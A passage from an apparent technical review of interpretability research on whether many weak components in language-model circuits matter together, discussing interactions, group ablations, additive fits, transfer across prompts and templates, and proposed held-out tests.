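In the OR case, both components look like part of the tail, although removing them together eliminates the whole effect. In the AND case, removing either component loses the same 2 logits, so adding their individual scores counts that loss twice. Two edges on one path behave like an AND, because patching the later edge overwrites the earlier one's change. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives this as a reason one score per edge is not enough.

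Backup heads act as a partial OR. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name-copying heads from the IOI circuit together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

### From pairs to large groups

For larger groups, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the joint effect of a set S is

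D(S) = Σ D(i) + Σ I(T)

The first sum covers the single components in S, and measuring each component alone gives only this sum. The second sum covers every subset T of two or more components. Each I(T) is the part of the joint effect of T that its smaller subsets do not account for. Three components have four such terms, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

Interactions matter especially for the tail because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of components. The 1,000 components in the first table form 499,500 pairs. If their single effects add up to 2, an average pairwise interaction of −0.000004 would cancel that total, even though it is 500 times smaller than the average single effect. Experiments on individual pairs would probably not detect an interaction that small.

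Knockouts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small show a large interaction between groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, and patched heads at every position in the sentence.

| Heads patched | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

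If the two groups did not interact, patching every head would lower the logit difference by 6.19. The interaction is −2.52, so patching every head lowers it less than patching the circuit alone, which was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Patching the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already patched. The effect of these weaker heads as a group therefore depends on the state of the strong ones. They help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched.

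The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how much components interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads twice, once by patching corrupted into clean and once by patching clean into corrupted. The two rankings differ only if heads interact with the rest of the model. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the rank correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When it swapped the two names instead, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. Elimadi's curves use swapped names, so interactions may distort them less than they distort the knockouts above, though the correlation is for heads and the curves are for edges.

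The reason is that interactions come from curvature in the model's response. If a patch moves one component's output by δ₁ and another change moves the stream it writes to by δ₂, the size of their interaction is at most

‖δ₁‖ · ‖δ₂‖ · (largest curvature of the output in that region)

Similar prompts make both changes small. If the later layers respond linearly over the whole region, the interaction is zero however large the changes are. Transformers compiled from programs are often close to this case. In 99 of 129 such models from a common benchmark, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between any component and the rest of the network. A method that assumes effects add can therefore do well on these models but fail on trained ones.

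### How well an additive model predicts group removal

An earlier test fitted the additive model directly to group removals. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) removed random groups of components from a network many times, then used linear regression to find a score wᵢ for each component such that

Y(S removed) ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components not in S

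One study divided GPT-2's weights into 64,512 small vectors and, for each example, ran 200,000 random removals that each set 2.5% of the vectors (about 1,600) to zero. It measured how strongly the model favoured the right next word in children's stories, then used regression to fit an additive model, which gives each vector a score and predicts the output by adding scores. On new random groups of the same size, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.85, so the additive model explained roughly 72% of the variation. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions, the correlation was 0.66, or about 44% of the variation. Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from estimation error instead of interactions between vectors, since the regression had only about three removals per score in GPT-2 and fewer than two in Phi-2.

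Shah and colleagues tested how well component scores predict an image classifier's outputs when 5% of its 22,720 components are removed together. Predictions from scores fitted to group removals had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one component at a time. A fitted score measures a component's average effect when many others are also missing, which is closer to what happens in a circuit test.

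But a high correlation does not show that the tail has any combined effect. Every removal in the fitting data takes out the same number of components, so adding a constant to all the scores and adjusting the intercept b to match would leave every prediction unchanged. The fit can therefore show which groups do more damage than others of the same size, but not whether thousands of weak components share a small positive contribution.

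### Choosing a group as a whole

If interactions matter, k components chosen together should have a larger effect than the k components with the highest individual scores. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) give each component a coefficient that moves it between its original value (at 0) and its value on a counterfactual prompt (at 1). They optimise all the coefficients together by gradient descent to maximise the change in the output, with a penalty that pushes each coefficient to 0 or 1 and keeps the number of 1s small.

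They tested the method on gender bias by measuring how much an intervention on attention heads changes the ratio between the probabilities of an anti-stereotypical and a stereotypical continuation. The score is the new ratio divided by the original ratio, minus 1.

| Model and dataset | Share of heads | Top k by single effect | Chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 10% | 0.191 | 0.203 |
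| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 40% | 0.205 | 0.233 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 10% | 0.450 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 40% | 0.415 | 2.747 |

The gain in GPT-2 medium is small, and the joint method does worse in one Llama setting. The largest gain is partly due to the scale used to measure effects. If two components each double the ratio, each scores 1 alone and the pair scores 3, although their effects on the logarithm of the ratio add up exactly. Even on a logarithmic scale, the jointly chosen heads in the last row have nearly four times the effect of the top k. A search for the largest possible change may also find groups that break the model rather than groups that normally produce the behaviour.

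*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also finds that methods that optimise the choice of edges jointly tend to outperform heuristic ones, though the advantage is smaller when the scores for individual edges are exact. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) repeatedly patch sets of heads and adjust the chance of including each head according to how much damage patching the sets that include it does. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better circuits than training only on single heads in all three models tested.

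Over 15 combinations of model and task, its default version scored 0.65 for the damage done by removing the circuit and 0.59 for faithfulness. Ranking heads by their exact single effects scored 0.64 and 0.59. On average, then, interactions had little effect on which heads ranked highest. The removal score covers only the top 25 or so heads, so the result is little evidence about lower-ranked heads, where interactions could matter more.

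### Features with no effect on their own

The clearest case of weak components that matter together comes from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each write to several later layers. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, removed these features one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any measured effect. They attribute the lack of effect from the other features to redundancy and compensation. Rounding could also contribute, because low-precision arithmetic can erase very small changes.

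They then kept only the K highest-ranked features on each prompt and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, where lower is better. These are the results for IOI.

| Model and ranking | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, single removal | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, gradient | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, single removal | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
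| Llama-3.2-1B, gradient | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

Ranking features by removing them one at a time selects slightly better features at K = 50 but hardly improves as K grows. Beyond about 200 features, there are no individual effects left to rank, and the method is no better than chance. The gradient ranking keeps improving, and Chen and colleagues report that it still orders features of medium and low importance accurately. In Gemma, fewer than 200 features on average have any effect when removed alone, so gradient circuits of 200 features must usually include some that have none. Those circuits are much closer to the original model than the single-removal circuits are, so having no effect when removed alone is poor evidence that a feature is useless.

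However, the ranking gives only a partial account. With 200 features, the gradient circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.43 in Llama and 0.55 in Gemma, far below 0.95, the level that requires many features from the tail.

Chen and colleagues also measured interactions between pairs of features by restoring the features instead of removing them. This reverses the signs, so an AND gives a positive interaction and an OR gives a negative one. A feature for words starting with "J" had an interaction of +0.156 with a feature for given names and −0.375 with one for "Jacob". Moving features up the ranking when they interacted positively with the top ones reduced the divergence in Llama from 1.33 to 1.22 at K = 50 but made no difference at K = 200.

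### When a circuit and its complement both fail

Researchers can measure the interaction between a circuit C and everything outside it from two faithfulness scores. Substituting the drops into the definition of F gives

F(C) + F(rest) = 1 + I(C, rest) / D(all)

If the effects of the two parts add, their scores sum to 1. If either part is enough on its own (an OR), each scores 1 and the sum is 2. If the behaviour needs both (an AND), each scores 0.

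For the IOI knockouts above, F is 0.61 for the 26 heads and −0.29 for the other 118. An additive model would predict 0.39 for the other 118. These heads cannot produce the behaviour alone, but removing them reduces it by 39%. A complement that scores near or below zero therefore does not show that the circuit is complete.

*Query Circuits* found that small circuits and their complements (the edges outside the circuit) both failed on multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The paper's score is 1 minus the distance between F and 1, with a minimum of 0. The complements scored only about 0.1 to 0.2, roughly the same as random sets of edges, whichever method had selected the circuit. The small circuits that EAP-IG found from a single question also scored only about 0.2. The paper's proposed explanation is that neither set contains a combination of edges that works by itself.

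This is consistent with an AND between the circuit and the rest of the model, but the score cannot confirm it. A complement that recovers almost nothing (F = 0.1) and one that greatly overshoots the model (F = 1.9) both score 0.1. Reporting F itself would distinguish them.

### Damage from the removal itself

Removing thousands of components can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to what the components do. Shah and colleagues point out that ablation moves later activations away from their normal range. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10 and each ablation shifts it by 0.1 in an unrelated direction. One shift hardly matters, but 1,000 of them combine into a shift of about 3.2. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, and the resulting errors would look like the effect of losing the tail's contribution.

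Random sets of the same size as the removed group are a useful comparison because removing them should cause a similar amount of general disturbance. Only damage beyond that is evidence that the chosen components matter for the task. Matching on size alone may not be enough. To check that their method depended on which heads they removed, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main name-copying heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing the name-copying heads revealed the known backups, but removing the matched sets did not.

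Chen and colleagues needed about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the top 100 from their gradient ranking, and they conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant. But a random sample that large probably includes many of the top 100, so the comparison does not show what the weak features can do without them. In *Query Circuits*, EAP-IG circuits for single astronomy questions did better than random circuits only once they had about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the graph. So for an individual question, the order of edges further down such a ranking may contain little information.

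The whole tail has no matching random set to compare it with. A circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small leaves 31,491 others, and any random set of that size would consist almost entirely of the same edges. An alternative is to measure how much the same removal damages other tasks. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues subtract the average of that damage from the damage to the target task. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest by signed score did about as much damage to the target task as removing the heads chosen by the strongest methods. On three tasks, however, the score after subtraction was negative, meaning that the removal damaged other tasks more on average than the target task.

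### A decisive test

The most informative experiment would remove random groups of edges of increasing size from one part of the tail, such as those ranked 1,001 to 8,000 for IOI. Researchers would score the edges by exact patching on half of the prompts, then measure the drop on the other half when they remove groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They would compare each group with control groups of the same size from the bottom half of the ranking, matched by layer and by how far the patch moves the activations. The drop beyond that of the controls should grow in proportion to group size if the contributions add up, stay near zero if the scores are errors, and appear suddenly in large groups if the edges are redundant. Leakage should produce drops and gains about equally often, and their typical size should grow as the square root of the group size.

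The groups also need to be tested both with the main circuit intact and with it ablated, because the heads outside the IOI circuit had opposite effects in the two conditions. Each group takes one run per prompt regardless of how many edges it contains, so most of the compute would be spent scoring edges individually. None of the studies above applies all of these steps to the tail of a faithfulness curve.

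## Whether small-effect components recur and transfer across prompts

A component that contributes to a behaviour should also contribute on prompts that weren't used to rank it. Researchers can test this by repeating the search on new prompts and seeing whether it finds the same components (recurrence). They can also run the original components on the new prompts and measure how much of the behaviour they produce (transfer). If a researcher ranks edges for IOI on one template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for names, places and objects, the four views predict different results for the edges in the tail.

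| Origin of the small effects | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Random measurement error | Different edges, no help | Different edges, no help |
| Interference | Same edges, little net help | Effects change size and sign, little net help |
| Many narrow mechanisms | Same edges, net help | Help only where the same conditions arise |
| One mechanism spread over many units | Same edges, net help | Net help wherever the model uses that mechanism |

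Recurrence alone does not rule out the view that the small effects are measurement artifacts, because a gradient estimate that is wrong in the same way on every prompt would return the same useless edges each time.

### Why recurrence and usefulness can come apart

Suppose a model has 1,000 interchangeable edges and needs any 100 of them. If two searches on different samples of prompts each pick 100 edges at random, the two sets will share about 10, giving a Jaccard index of 10/190, or about 0.05. Despite this small overlap, both sets work on both samples.

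An edge can also rank high on every prompt when researchers rank edges by absolute effect, even though its average effect is zero. For example, it might add 0.3 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtract 0.3 on the other half.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected the top 10% of units on each of 1,000 examples, for six tasks and five models. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, those that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 89% of an example's circuit. For single neurons, the figure was 4%. But removing the few recurring neurons reduced the models' accuracy by about half of its normal level, on top of the reduction from removing random neurons. On a Boolean logic task, the same heads and MLP blocks recurred in most examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

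Heads and MLP blocks were also not very task-specific. Removing the ones for a given task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the ones for other tasks did. For neurons, the difference was 29 points. A large component may therefore recur because the model needs it for almost any text.

The experiment removed only units that recurred in at least half of the examples, so it did not test the other 96% of a typical neuron circuit, where narrow mechanisms would be. Those neurons could be noise, or each could matter on a minority of prompts.

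### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the rule of a task fixed and varied only the words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each condition in five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits of roughly 400 to 3,600 edges.

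The circuits looked specialised when judged by overlap. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands, with an average Jaccard index of 0.385 compared with 0.366 in the largest model. Edges present in all five conditions made up 74% of an average circuit in the smallest model but only 27% in the largest. However, most edges that appeared in only one condition were unstable even within it, as 87–93% of them turned up in just one of the three samples.

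The circuits nevertheless worked on one another's prompts. The edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model, but the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of it in every model above 70M parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues also added each band's own edges to those common to all five conditions, then measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

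| Model | Gain on the same band (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) | Gain from random edges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

Edges found for one band therefore helped the other conditions 81–97% as much as their own. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

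They describe the added edges as the ones unique to a single condition, but they seem to have added more than those. In all five models, the gain on the same band equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. This would happen if they had added every remaining edge of the circuit, including edges found in two, three or four conditions. They also report that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing once the edges found in at least three conditions are included. The table is therefore stronger evidence that whole circuits transfer than that their rarest edges do.

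Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of prompts with common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 72% of prompts with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words kept more edges. But if the extra edges explain the difference, they must help on rare words.

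### What the transfer test could detect

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the model, remained on the original band. It shrank to at most 1.2 points under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resample ablation probably caused it. This is uncertain because the circuits in the three largest models hardly worked under zero ablation, which left little room for an advantage.

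The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. That is fairly sensitive for a whole circuit but not for the small effects in its tail. In Elimadi's IOI curve, the 7,000 edges ranked 1,001 to 8,000 raise faithfulness by only 0.04, which may not change the model's top answer on any prompt and so may not affect accuracy. The circuits' output distributions also differed from the full model's by a KL divergence of 0.21–0.71, so even an accurate circuit left out part of what the model does.

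To check that their method could find real specialisation, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue word, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word. After the other cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the last three layers and that recall depended on the MLPs in those layers.

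In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and adding one rule's edges did not help on the other rule. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms in separate parts of a network. It might still miss hundreds of weak mechanisms that each matter on a few prompts.

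A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model, and only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage, 1.9 points, on the original band. But circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the uneven transfer was reversed.

### Keeping all of a component's outgoing edges

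The result of a circuit test also depends on which edges the researcher restores. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B. In an edge-level evaluation, only that edge carries head A's clean value, while in a source-level evaluation, every edge leaving head A carries it, including those the search rejected.

For the edges common to all five conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues found edge-level accuracy of 12–62% and source-level accuracy of 51–99%. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. An incomplete set of edges can therefore seem nearly sufficient in the source-level test, because that test restores thousands of other edges.

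Source-level evaluation is a fair test of the claim that certain heads are enough, but it is misleading when the claim is about particular edges.

### Circuits for different sentence patterns

Changing a prompt's template can affect the circuit much more than changing its words. Wu and colleagues used their conductance-based scores to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. The researchers argue that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

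Part of the separation may come from where the clean and corrupted prompts differ. In some templates, an early noun changes number, as in "The book from the teachers" and "The books from the teachers". In others, the last word changes, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". Attention heads have to carry information about an early noun to the final position, but information about the last word is already there. The two kinds of prompt could therefore need different early edges even if the model chooses the verb in the same way.

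Wu and colleagues give one example of failed transfer, between prompts that differ in this respect. They took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". The probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones was 0.12 in the full model and −0.22 with the transferred circuit. They interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. However, the corrupted prompt should itself favour the wrong forms, so without its score we can't rule out that the circuit recovered nothing. When the second prompt's circuit was run on the first prompt, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

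They also used the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues to test, on two Python tasks, whether sparse training leads a model to use one circuit for all templates. For choosing a closing quotation mark, the average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar loss. For predicting what follows "else" or "elif", it was 0.39 in both models. Overlap between templates rose as the models kept fewer weights, but so did overlap between circuits for the two tasks, so sparser models may just reuse the same few parts regardless of task.

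In these models, circuits for different templates still had roughly half of their edges in common, with an index of 0.31 to 0.39. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03.

### Testing circuits on task variants

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* directly measured whether circuits transfer across prompts. It created 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the underlying rule. For each variant, it used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small and in two larger models, then measured that circuit's faithfulness on the other variants. A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

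| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap was again a poor guide to transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that did not transfer at all.

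The same paper showed how averaging over mixed prompts can lengthen a tail. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's circuit for an even mixture of addition and object-in-box questions was faithful on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% were also in both single-task circuits, 55% were only in the boxes circuit, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 2% were in neither. An edge that matters on only half of the prompts has half the average effect it would have on its own task, so it drops in the ranking. Elimadi's IOI prompts combine two orders of the names, so some of the edges in that tail could be strong for one order. Plotting a separate curve for each order would show how many.

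### Equally faithful circuits with little in common

Even with the prompts fixed, a search can find very different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* penalised a second search for reusing edges from the first. It found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.04), while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches with this penalty, only 11 edges appeared every time, but those 11 alone gave the right name on over 90% of prompts.

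From these 11, the researchers reduced the circuit to three edges, which gave the right answer on 86.7% of prompts. The edges form a path from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. In the full model, head 10.7 lowers the right name's score, so this circuit probably works differently from the full model. Zero ablation removes the signals that direct the head's attention, which should leave it attending evenly to the whole sentence. Because the head lowers the scores of names it attends to and "John" occurs twice, it would lower "John" more than "Mary", and the circuit would get the right answer by counting names.

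Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. All three would therefore fall in the tail of small effects if measured by single removals. This pattern resembles an OR, which is odd for edges on a single path, so other parts of the network must also be involved.

A search finds more alternative circuits when it has to reproduce less of the model's behaviour. With another method, the lowest overlap between circuits from different random starting points was 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution. Some of the apparent freedom to choose different circuits therefore comes from requiring only the right answer, and a search for the last few percent of the model's behaviour would have less freedom.

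The paper also found that changing only the names in IOI prompts changed the circuits that plain EAP selected, and that these circuits overlapped less as they grew. Lower-ranked edges therefore recurred less often when the names changed. Either random error or narrow mechanisms that respond to particular names would produce this pattern.

### Whether the findings conflict

The token-frequency and template results are compatible, because the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes.

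| | What varied | Search | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | ACDC, averaged over 1,050 prompts | Accuracy on other bands |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | CEAP, one prompt at a time | Overlap between circuits |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | EAP-IG, averaged over 600 prompts | Faithfulness on other variants |

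Circuits for common and rare words had low overlap but still transferred, so low overlap between templates does not establish that the model uses different mechanisms for them. Good transfer between common and rare words is also no evidence about transfer to new sentence patterns, because every prompt in the agreement replication had the same pattern.

The task-variant results fit with both. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred both ways, but most pairs of IOI variants did not. Sequence completion is very similar to the copying task in the frequency experiment. Some changes of wording therefore change which edges the model needs, though how much depends on the task.

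None of these results directly concerns the low-ranked edges at the far end of a faithfulness curve. The circuits contained only the highest-ranked edges or those that survived pruning, and the transfer tests evaluated each circuit as a whole. A circuit could transfer well because of its strong edges even if its weak ones contributed nothing.

### Testing the tail on held-out prompts

A direct test would rank the edges on one sample and measure what the tail adds on another. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it could work as follows:

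1. Rank all the edges on prompts from one template, and set aside those ranked 1,001 to 8,000 as the tail.
2. On held-out prompts from the same template, with new names, measure how much F rises when these edges join the top 1,000.
3. On prompts from a new template, start with that template's own top 1,000 edges and add the tail from the original template.
4. Repeat the third step with the new template's own tail, ranked on separate prompts.

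Each step also needs a matched control group, as in the group-removal test described earlier. The third step uses the new template's own main circuit so that a failure of the strong edges is not mistaken for a failure of the tail.

If the tail helps no more than the control group in the second step, its edges are probably errors or interference. Exact patching could distinguish these, because single edges would have the same effects on new prompts if the cause were interference, but not if it were error. If the tail helps on the original template, and also helps on the new template about as much as the new template's own tail, the edges probably belong to a mechanism that both templates use. If only the new template's own tail helps on the new template, the useful edges are specific to a template. Repeating the comparison for separate groups of names would show whether they are also specific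 to certain names.

The test would need more prompts than most circuit studies use. On Elimadi's curve, the tail's gain of 0.04 corresponds to about 0.28 logits. If the gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, detecting a drop to 0.14 logits on the new template with 80% power would take about 800 prompts from each template. The test would also need many pairs of templates, since the IOI variants ranged from full transfer to none.
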